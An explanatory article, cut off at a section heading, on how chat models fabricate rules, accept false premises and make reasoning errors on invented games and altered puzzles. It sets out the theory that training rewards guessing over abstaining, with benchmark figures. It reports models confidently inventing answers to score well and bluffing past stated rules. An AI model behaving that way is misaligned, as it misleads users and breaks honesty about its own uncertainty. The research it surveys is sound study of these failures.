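# Chat models on fictional rules and new concepts: fabrication, false premises and reasoning error

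## What goes wrong when a chat model meets invented rules

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. People mostly ask these programs about real things, but they also ask about things that exist only in the conversation: a game someone made up over lunch, a law for an imaginary country, a technical term with no meaning. The answers are often fine, but sometimes the model adds rules that nobody gave it, builds on a false claim in the user's question, or has the rules right and still reaches the wrong result. Researchers tend to call all of these errors "hallucination". Philosophers dispute whether the word fits, including Pantsar and Fabry (2024) in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*.

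There are three main explanations. Training may reward the model more for guessing than for admitting it doesn't know. The model may follow familiar patterns from its training text instead of the rules in the conversation. Or it may go along with whatever the user appears to believe.

### How developers make a chat model

All three explanations depend on how chat models are trained, which happens roughly in two stages. In the first, developers run an enormous body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the network gave to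 the true next token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average much more.

That formula does not include truth. Truth affects the output indirectly, because people write more true sentences than false ones on most subjects. When the training text contains little about a subject, the network still assigns probabilities and produces a likely-sounding continuation. Pantsar and Fabry attribute chatbots' factual mistakes to this reliance on probabilistic patterns.

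After the first stage, a network will continue any text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. The second stage trains it to answer. Developers train it to imitate sample answers, then have people rate its own answers and adjust it towards the kind that raters prefer. For mathematics or computer code, an automatic checker can do the rating. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026) describes the two stages as training for plausible language followed by rewards for helpful and persuasive replies. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's account of a study of almost 5,000 chatbot summaries of scientific texts, suggests that human raters may teach models to favour answers that sound helpful over answers that are accurate.

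Researchers test chat models on invented material because a correct answer about the real world is ambiguous. A model that correctly gives the rules of chess may have worked something out, or it may be repeating one of many thousands of pages about chess. No such pages exist for a game that a researcher has just invented. The researcher also knows everything about the game, so any rule the model adds is easy to spot. With a question about medieval tax law, a surprising claim might be an invention or might be something the examiner never learned.

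An invented game is only partly new, because the researcher describes it with familiar words like "stones" and "take", which carry their usual associations. An invention also stops being new once it is published. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* recounts how Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues put papers about a made-up disease online. They credited the funding to a "Galactic Triad" and, in at least one paper, stated openly that the whole thing was made up. Chatbots went on to present the disease as real. By then it was in the written record, so a model that repeated it was repeating a source, even if the source was absurd.

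### The stones game

Suppose a user types in these rules. Each player starts with 5 stones. On a turn, a player either takes 2 stones from a pile or gives 1 stone to the opponent. A player who holds exactly 7 stones must pass. Ana takes 2, then Ben takes 2. What happens next?

Ana started with 5 and took 2, so she holds 7 and must pass. That is the expected answer. Ben also holds 7, so he must pass too. Passing moves no stones, so both players will still hold 7 and have to pass in every later round. This deadlock is not stated in the rules, but it follows from them, and a model that also pointed it out would be reasoning well.

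Here are five answers that would be wrong.

| What the model answers | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Ana has seven stones, and seven stones wins. | It invented a rule. |
| Ana started with 5 and took 2, so she has 8 and can move. | It miscounted. |
| A player with exactly 7 must pass. Ana has 7, so she gives Ben a stone. | It misapplied a stated rule. |
| Play goes on until someone takes the last stone and wins. | It imported a rule from another game. |
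| By the Keeper's clause Ana takes again, which gives her 9. | It accepted a clause that the user made up. |

The first answer is a *fabrication*, meaning that the model states as established a rule, fact or definition that neither the prompt (the text the user supplied) nor the world supports. The fourth is also a fabrication, but the rule it states is a real one from a different game. In the usual form of Nim, an old game in which players remove stones from piles, whoever takes the last stone wins. A model trained on a lot of text about Nim is therefore likely to put "wins" near "last stone".

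The miscount and the illegal gift are *reasoning errors*, wrong conclusions drawn from rules and facts that the model has stated correctly. In the miscount, the model wrote down 5 and 2 and got 8. In the illegal gift, it wrote down that Ana must pass and then had her do something else.

After giving the rules above, the user asks, "Ana uses the Keeper's clause to take again. How many stones does she have now?" The rules have no Keeper's clause, so the question contains an *unsupported premise*, a claim that is not in the stated rules. The answer of 9 is correct arithmetic, since 7 and 2 make 9, but it relies on the nonexistent clause to let Ana move when the rules make her pass.

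This case is harder because the user invented the game and can change its rules at will. Had the user written "let's add a Keeper's clause that lets a player with 7 take again", the clause would be a stated rule and 9 would be correct. But the user mentioned the clause as though it were already in force. The model should reply that the rules so far have no such clause, and that Ana would have 9 if the user wants to add one.

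The rules of the stones game contain no winning condition, so the right response to the question of who wins is an *abstention*, here the reply that the answer is undetermined. Naming Ana or Ben would require a fabricated rule. So would the more tempting reply that the game is a draw because neither player can move, which is how chess treats stalemate.

It takes some judgment to decide whether a text supports an answer, because ordinary readers often go beyond what it literally says. In *Early Conversations with ChatGPT* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan reproduces one of his chats with ChatGPT from the weeks after its release, about a room containing a box, a basket and a chair. Shanahan asked for something that was not in the box, and ChatGPT offered the chair. Strictly, the description doesn't rule out a chair inside the box, but most people would give the same answer, and it would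 be unreasonable to call that fabrication.

### Three conversations

Another of Shanahan's chats shows how the categories of error can overlap. Alfred picks up a bucket of water, tips the contents into a pond, carries the bucket into the house and turns it upside down. Asked where the bucket ended up, ChatGPT correctly placed it in the house, but added that Alfred had filled it with water from the pond. That event is fabricated, and it reverses what happened. Shanahan then asked whether the floor got wet. It would stay dry in his story, where the bucket was empty, and get soaked in ChatGPT's version, where it was full. ChatGPT replied that the floor might be wet or dry, depending on how careful Alfred was, which fits neither version.

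The same early version of ChatGPT could also reject a premise if it was absurd enough. When Shanahan asked how many pianos it would take to eat a banana, it replied that pianos are inanimate and cannot eat. A "Keeper's clause" is more likely to mislead the model because it sounds like something a game might have.

Also soon after the release, cwillu, a user of the web forum LessWrong, tried ChatGPT on the 2-4-6 task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. One player has a secret rule about ordered triples of numbers and gives an example that fits. The other player proposes more triples, learns which of them fit, and tries to work out the rule. Before the game started, ChatGPT replied that it was familiar with the task but fabricated a description of this real puzzle, saying that the player has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10.

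cwillu explained the game properly and gave 1, 2, 3 as a fitting triple. The secret rule was any three numbers between 0 and 5, in any order. What followed was a run of four guesses:

1. ChatGPT proposed ten triples, of which only 0, 0, 0 fitted, and concluded that all three numbers had to be the same. The opening example, 1, 2, 3, already ruled this out.
2. After a reminder it switched to ascending order and cited 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 0 as examples. But 0, 0, 0 does not ascend, and cwillu had just rejected seven triples that do, 2, 4, 6 among them.
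3. It proposed ten more triples. Seven fitted, including 2, 3, 1. It then settled on "ascending, descending or all the same", which 2, 3, 1 contradicts.
4. It finally tried consecutive integers, although 1, 1, 1 had fitted one round earlier. When that failed too, it asked for the answer.

People often guess wrong in this game, but each of ChatGPT's four guesses conflicted with evidence already in the conversation. The second is the clearest reasoning error, because ChatGPT wrote out the rule next to a counterexample. The transcript doesn't show whether ChatGPT drew a bad conclusion from 1, 2, 3 in its first guess or whether 1, 2, 3 had no influence on the answer. ChatGPT also presented the third guess as fact, calling it "the rule you have selected", so a failed inference looked much like a fabricated rule.

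While giving a hint in the transcript, cwillu also referred to 3, 4, 6 as one of ChatGPT's original examples, but the published list has no such triple. ChatGPT apologised and carried on. It seems to have accepted an unsupported premise that nobody had planted as a test, but this is weak evidence because cwillu later corrected several copying slips in the post, and the missing triple may be another.

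The next case is from 2025 and involves much stronger systems. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman quotes a set of experiments relayed by the economist Gary Smith. In the first, Abhijit Mahabal described a chess variant to OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves in this variant, so the piece next to the rook still moves like a knight and only its name has changed. o1 missed this and praised the "fresh layer of complexity". Mahabal then added a twist suggested by Douglas Hofstadter, in which the knights are carved to look like bishops and the bishops to look like knights. This makes the game look like ordinary chess as well as play like it. o1 worked on this version for 28 seconds and produced 1,406 words, which included advice to look for brand-new tactics.

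Smith tried a simpler game, 90-degree tic-tac-toe, in which the players turn the empty three-by-three grid a quarter turn to the right before they start. The grid looks the same afterwards, so the game is the same. The model partly recognized this in its first reply, saying that the gameplay "might remain the same" but that the new perspective could make for a novel experience. Smith then asked whether it would be better to rotate the grid to the right or to the left. The question assumed without support that the direction makes a difference, and the model accepted the assumption. It replied that a right turn would make the game more approachable and a left turn would add subtle complexity. When Smith asked which would be harder for expert players, the model chose the left turn, saying that it disrupts their ingrained patterns.

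Smith thought the model failed because it could not visualise the grid. Gelman compares the output to that of a student bluffing through an essay question by stringing together associations that resemble past writing on the topic. Neither account explains very well why the model came close to the right answer at the start and then abandoned it. Smith's leading questions would explain that, but a single conversation, with no neutrally worded version for comparison, isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

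Later models did better. Readers who commented on Gelman's post reported that GPT-5.2 spotted the chess trick immediately in the mode that reasons before answering. Gemini 3's default fast version failed "miserably", but the reasoning version then caught the mistake. Another reader put Smith's tic-tac-toe question to Gemini 3 Pro, which correctly answered that turning the board once before the game changes nothing. It wrongly added that the game would become far more complex if the board turned after every move. A turn moves rows to columns and diagonals to diagonals, so three in a row stays three in a row however often the board turns.

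These are single trials by blog readers. One of the readers pointed out that Smith's puzzles were on the internet by then, so the solution may have been in a newer model's training data, or the model may have found it through a search. A new puzzle of the same kind would be a better test.

### Whether readers notice

The people who found the mistakes above were looking for them and had the rules at hand. Ordinary readers are in a worse position, even on subjects they know. In a 2026 study from Radboud University (which collects its work on the subject under *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*), people who knew *The Lord of the Rings* mostly missed the false statements that a chatbot made about it. These readers could check the statements against their memory of Tolkien's invented world, which is in print, while someone reading about the stones game for the first time has no such memory.

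A conversational manner seems to make a chatbot's mistakes easier to believe. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was. The friendlier style weakened their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a verification website made them more sceptical. A newly invented game has no such website, so the reader has to check the chatbot's answers against the rules.

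## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their paper is the most developed case for the guessing explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a revised version with new experiments appeared in the journal Nature the next year. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which is broader than fabrication because it includes mistakes such as a wrong letter count. They first explain why pretraining, the first stage of training, produces errors, and then why later training doesn't remove them.

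### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a language model does badly at labelling statements as valid or invalid, it must also produce errors when it writes. A model can be used to label statements because it assigns a probability to every text, and a high probability can count as the label "valid".

Call the set of valid texts V and the set of plausible but wrong texts E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Half of the marking test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data. The other half consists of texts picked at random from E. The model labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The bound is then

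err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the marking test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. It is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies.

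The factor of 2 arises because each wrong text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model labels that text valid, its probability of writing it must be above 1/|E|, and so more than twice the text's share of the test. The two subtracted terms are there because the model can also fail the test by labelling valid texts invalid.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. The threshold is 1/364, just above 1/365, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the valid date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

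A second theorem covers arbitrary facts, where no pattern would let a model work out one answer from the others. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The exact statement subtracts some corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 1.5 percentage points at a hundred million examples.

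The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, since real text contains many errors that a model can copy. The proof also assumes calibration, which limits the result more. A program that always replies "I don't know" never says anything false, but its miscalibration, δ, is large, so the bound doesn't rule it out. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its average −log p by rescaling its probabilities. Later training doesn't push δ down in this way, so the theorem covers only models that have had no training after pretraining.

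Chatbots are notorious for fabricating references, and this is also awkward for the theory. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as catalogues, web pages and other people's reference lists, so few of them should be one-off facts. In the Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That may well be true, but the theorem about one-off facts doesn't predict it.

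### Why later training leaves the errors in

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with even a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, so abstaining is never the best way to maximize the score.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply of "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn a 5 or 6.

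They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. Most people would rather ask GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini has the higher accuracy. When both models were instructed to answer every question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini seems able to answer at least as many questions correctly, and had the lower accuracy in the first comparison because it declined when it was uncertain.

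Benchmark scores affect a model indirectly, when developers choose which version to keep. The human ratings used in the second stage of training affect it more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and automatic scoring systems learn the same preference from them. A model can then earn more reward for a plausible fabrication than for an honest "I don't know".

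Kalai and colleagues base this view on an argument about incentives. They didn't run the most direct test, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without.

### Charging for wrong answers

They propose to change the scoring. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the examiner. A model with probability q of being right can expect

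q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

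| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that the model can adjust, and that the big general benchmarks should adopt the scheme, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

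In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Just stating a penalty of 1 point raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

The models responded to the stated penalty, but not nearly enough. They may overestimate their chances of being right, or training may have left them with a habit of answering that an instruction can't fully override. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Only the second fits the guessing explanation well, since a model that believes its wrong answer isn't bluffing.

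The same experiment shows why developers who look only at accuracy might reject a fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary instructions, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52.

### Are they guesses or hallucinations?

The blogger Scott Alexander made a popular version of the argument in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. Alexander used to guess on multiple-choice tests at school, but never answered a history question with "John Smith", although that would occasionally have been right. A wholly invented essay, in which Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of success, and embarrassment stops nearly everyone from trying it. Models have no embarrassment, and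 over trillions of training examples even wild guesses are sometimes rewarded. On this view a false answer is the model's best guess, and the word "hallucination" makes an ordinary exam tactic sound like madness. Alexander adds that the model knows it is guessing, citing research in which internal features related to deception became active while models hallucinated.

Pretraining does punish wrong guesses, contrary to what this view claims. The −log p formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a network that is unsure does best by spreading its probability to match the real odds. The unwarranted confidence appears when the program picks one continuation from that spread and prints it in the same assured tone as everything else. The school exam is a much better analogy for the second stage of training, which uses raters and benchmarks to score finished answers.

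The claim about knowledge is also weak. In people, brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person is equally sure of both, so an internal difference doesn't prove that anyone knows they are making something up. For this reason some critics prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a person reports without intent to deceive. Still, the SimpleQA experiment partly supports Alexander. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they must have some usable signal of which answers are doubtful.

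In the LessWrong post *brambleboy's Shortform*, brambleboy gives a different reply, that explanations such as the missing incentive to say "I don't know" are partial. A simpler explanation, brambleboy thinks, covers more of the odd behaviour: the model is predicting what a hypothetical AI assistant might say. Such an assistant would normally have an answer, so the model writes one. It's hard to tell this explanation from the reward one by looking at answers, because changing the rewards would also change what kind of assistant the model predicts.

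### How often current models guess

If guessing depends on training, models from different developers should guess at different rates, even when they know similar amounts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced as a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, this is

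incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining when it doesn't have the right one. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%, even though only a fifth of its replies were wrong.

The rate varies widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's rate at medium effort is also 4%, so the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model.

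Knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. That is roughly 57% of the 21 questions it didn't get right. The same rate for the small model LFM3-1.7B is 8%, one of the lowest. A model can get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, however many there are.

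Rates can also change quickly within one company. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so OpenAI evidently didn't have to sacrifice right answers to reduce wrong ones. This is good evidence that developers can influence guessing, but it doesn't show that the scoring of abstentions caused the drop, because many things changed between the two models.

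All of these questions are about the real world. Some of the wrong answers included in the rate may come from bad sources or mixed-up facts, where the model had no particular reason for doubt.

### What the view explains in the stones game

The guessing explanation accounts well for the answer that Ana wins because she has seven stones. The stated rules don't determine a winner, and a model that has learned to always give an answer will make one up. Web search wouldn't help, because nobody has published the game. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing useful.

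Rewards for guessing don't fully explain why models invent answers about fictional rules, though. Most benchmarks give zero to "I don't know Kalai's birthday", which only describes the model's own knowledge. But when a game's rules leave out how to win, "The rules don't say who wins" is a true statement about the game. A sensible grader would give it full marks, so guessing isn't the best policy. The explanation also has to assume that test questions nearly always have an answer, and that models carry the habit of answering over to questions that don't. That seems likely. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare real ones, which fits this assumption.

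A reward for guessing does not explain the illegal gift, however. The model had already written that Ana must pass, so it had the information it needed to answer correctly. "Ana passes" would have scored a point under any of the scoring rules above, and the gift would have scored zero or less.

In a similar case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it said 2 or 3, but the answer is 1. The model reads the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor model, meaning one badly suited to the task. The theorem still applies, because it covers errors of every kind. But the reward for guessing explains only why DeepSeek-V3 gave a number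 instead of declining, and the number was wrong because the model couldn't count the letters.

One could test the guessing explanation by giving a model the stones game with and without a stated penalty of 3 points for wrong answers. If the explanation is right, the penalty should make invented winners rarer but have much less effect on illegal gifts, unless the model detects uncertainty in its own reasoning.

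The explanation also doesn't account for which guess a model makes. A model that must say how a player wins a made-up stone game could answer reaching seven stones, having the most stones or passing first. Rewards for answering don't explain why it would instead choose the rule from Nim, where the player who takes the last stone wins.

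## The view that familiar patterns displace the stated rules

A model that gives the stones game the ending of Nim may have picked the closest game it knows and answered from that game's rules, which would explain why it guessed that ending. This could also explain the illegal gift, because in most games players move on their turn, and a rule that forces a player to pass is unusual.

### Old tasks with new rules

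In an early test of this idea, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions behind each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. To add 15 and 14, you add 5 and 4, write 0 and carry 1, which gives 30. Someone who forgot about the base would say 29, which isn't a number in base nine. GPT-4 got 98% of the sums right in base ten and 39% in base nine, although the prompt included the base and an instruction to think step by step.

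Wu and colleagues also altered chess by swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops. (Mahabal's variant, which fooled o1, also swapped how the two pieces move, so it changed only their names.) The model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal, a task on which random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time under the normal rules and 54% in the variant.

The researchers added a much easier question to each task to check whether GPT-4 had understood the new conditions. GPT-4 could usually say which number comes next in base nine (90%), and it always knew where the swapped knights and bishops started. It therefore had the information it needed about the chess variant, but it still judged openings little better than chance.

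GPT-4 did more than recite. Its score on base-nine addition rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. They tested models from early 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models add in base nine.

### Believable conclusions

Beliefs about the world can interfere with logic in much the same way. For example, someone might argue that all nurses work shifts and some shift workers are parents, so some nurses are parents. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the shift workers who are parents might all be bakers.

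*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. The revised version of the paper reports tests on people and five models, including GPT-3.5. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. When nonsense words replaced the real ones, both leaned only slightly towards answering "valid". On a much easier task, such as saying what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, accuracy was high and beliefs had no detectable effect on it. Belief therefore seems to override logic mainly when the logic is hard.

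Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the same bias in later models. Their score is the average of two gaps in accuracy. For valid arguments, the gap is accuracy with true conclusions minus accuracy with false ones, and for invalid arguments it is accuracy with false conclusions minus accuracy with true ones. A score of 0 means belief has no influence, and a score of 1 means it decides every answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. It correctly rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true ones. Its score was therefore about 0.35. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the score fell to 0.10. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3-14B, a newer model,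 from 0.21 to below 0.02.

So written reasoning removes most of this bias, at least in these models, but researchers are still working on the problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) is an entry to a competition whose scoring lowers a system's accuracy if believability affects its verdicts.

### Later models on altered puzzles

In an old riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version of this one, only five people take an egg, so the sixth is simply left in the basket.

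Nine models, all with their thinking modes off, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In nearly all their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35% of the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86%. The question "How is it possible?" may partly explain the errors, since it suggests that something needs explaining, but the human participants read the same wording.

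Models that reason at length can also go wrong in this way. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. In their version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual sequence. This is a fabrication because the model replaced a stated rule with one nobody had given.

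Jang and colleagues separated such cases from plain misunderstanding by scoring only the attempts in which the model had understood the new condition. An automatic judge decided this from the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning. On altered competition mathematics, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B scored 59% by this measure, and its reasoning counterpart QwQ-32B scored 49%. The margins of error overlap, so QwQ may not be worse, but its long reasoning evidently didn't solve the problem.

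*Semantic Deception* (2025) also found mixed results, using simple additions that carried more misleading everyday meaning at each level. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. But DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary one, and the reasoning model's success rate halved between the first level and the fourth. Sometimes a reasoning model replied to the addition as though it were a sentence.

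### Competing paths to an answer

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this example to introduce a mathematical account of how a familiar pattern can determine a model's answer even when it doesn't fit the question.

In their account, a prompt contains "keys", such as "50 metres" or "car wash". Each key calls up a task, such as choosing how to cover a distance or getting a car cleaned. A key and its task form a path to an answer. The probability of an answer is the sum, over all paths, of the path's weight times the probability that the path leads to that answer.

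Let z be the prompt, s the shortcut path and c the correct path, with y_s and y_c as their answers. Under some assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive

P(y_s | z) / P(y_c | z) ≳ (π(s) / π(c)) · (P(y_s | z, s) / P(y_c | z, c))

Here π is how common a path is in the training text, and ≳ means "at least, approximately". The first ratio on the right compares how common the two paths are, and the second compares how firmly each leads to its answer. If the walking path were 20 times as common as the car-washing path (an invented figure) and both led equally firmly to their answers, the odds would be 20 to 1 for walking, or a probability of about 95%.

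The derivation assumes that only these two paths matter and that neither leads to the other's answer. It also assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths. The conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption, because if reading the words "car wash" in context can't favour the correct path, frequency almost entirely determines the answer.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the prompt multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to a factor of B. In the worst case for the shortcut, the prompt divides its weight by B and multiplies the correct path's weight by B, so the shortcut is certain to have more weight only if it is more than B² times as common as the correct path. With B = 3 the threshold is 9, so a shortcut 20 times as common is certain to have more weight. With B = 5 the threshold is 25, and the same shortcut is no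 longer certain to. A model that uses context better would have a larger B, which would fit the big differences between models on the altered riddles. But Hu and colleagues measured neither B nor the frequencies, since they had no access to the companies' training text.

### Two scientists and one decisive fact

The same researchers built 2,925 questions about pairs of very similar scientists. Each question has a short biography that fits both people, then a fact that rules one out. One biography describes a theoretical physicist who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and gave a prestigious lecture, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

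In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. These checks show whether the model had the facts it needed. Another version of the question included both scientists' profiles in the prompt. None of the models could search the web.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both checks were right | Wrong with profiles supplied |
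|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 0% |

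Every model sometimes chose the wrong scientist even though it had answered both checks correctly. At low thinking, 61% of Claude's errors were of this kind. In a few of these cases, the correct check answers may have been luck, because a model that answers two yes-or-no questions at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Gemini's low error rates also deserve some caution, since Gemini wrote the first version of the questions.

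The last column makes it hard to apply these results to invented games. The errors almost disappeared when the profiles were in the prompt. The rules of the stones game are also in the prompt, so this evidence suggests that a model should have little trouble using them. The errors on the scientist questions mostly reflect a failure to recall a known fact when it is needed.

Hu and colleagues' everyday scenarios are closer to the stones game, because the prompt contains the constraint. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a repair bay to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap. The user can drive the mower there or walk over without it. The researchers took the tempting associations from a large survey of word associations and had GPT turn them into 500 two-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model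 36.4%. So models sometimes overlook a constraint in the prompt, although the better ones did so rarely.

### Inventions that models share

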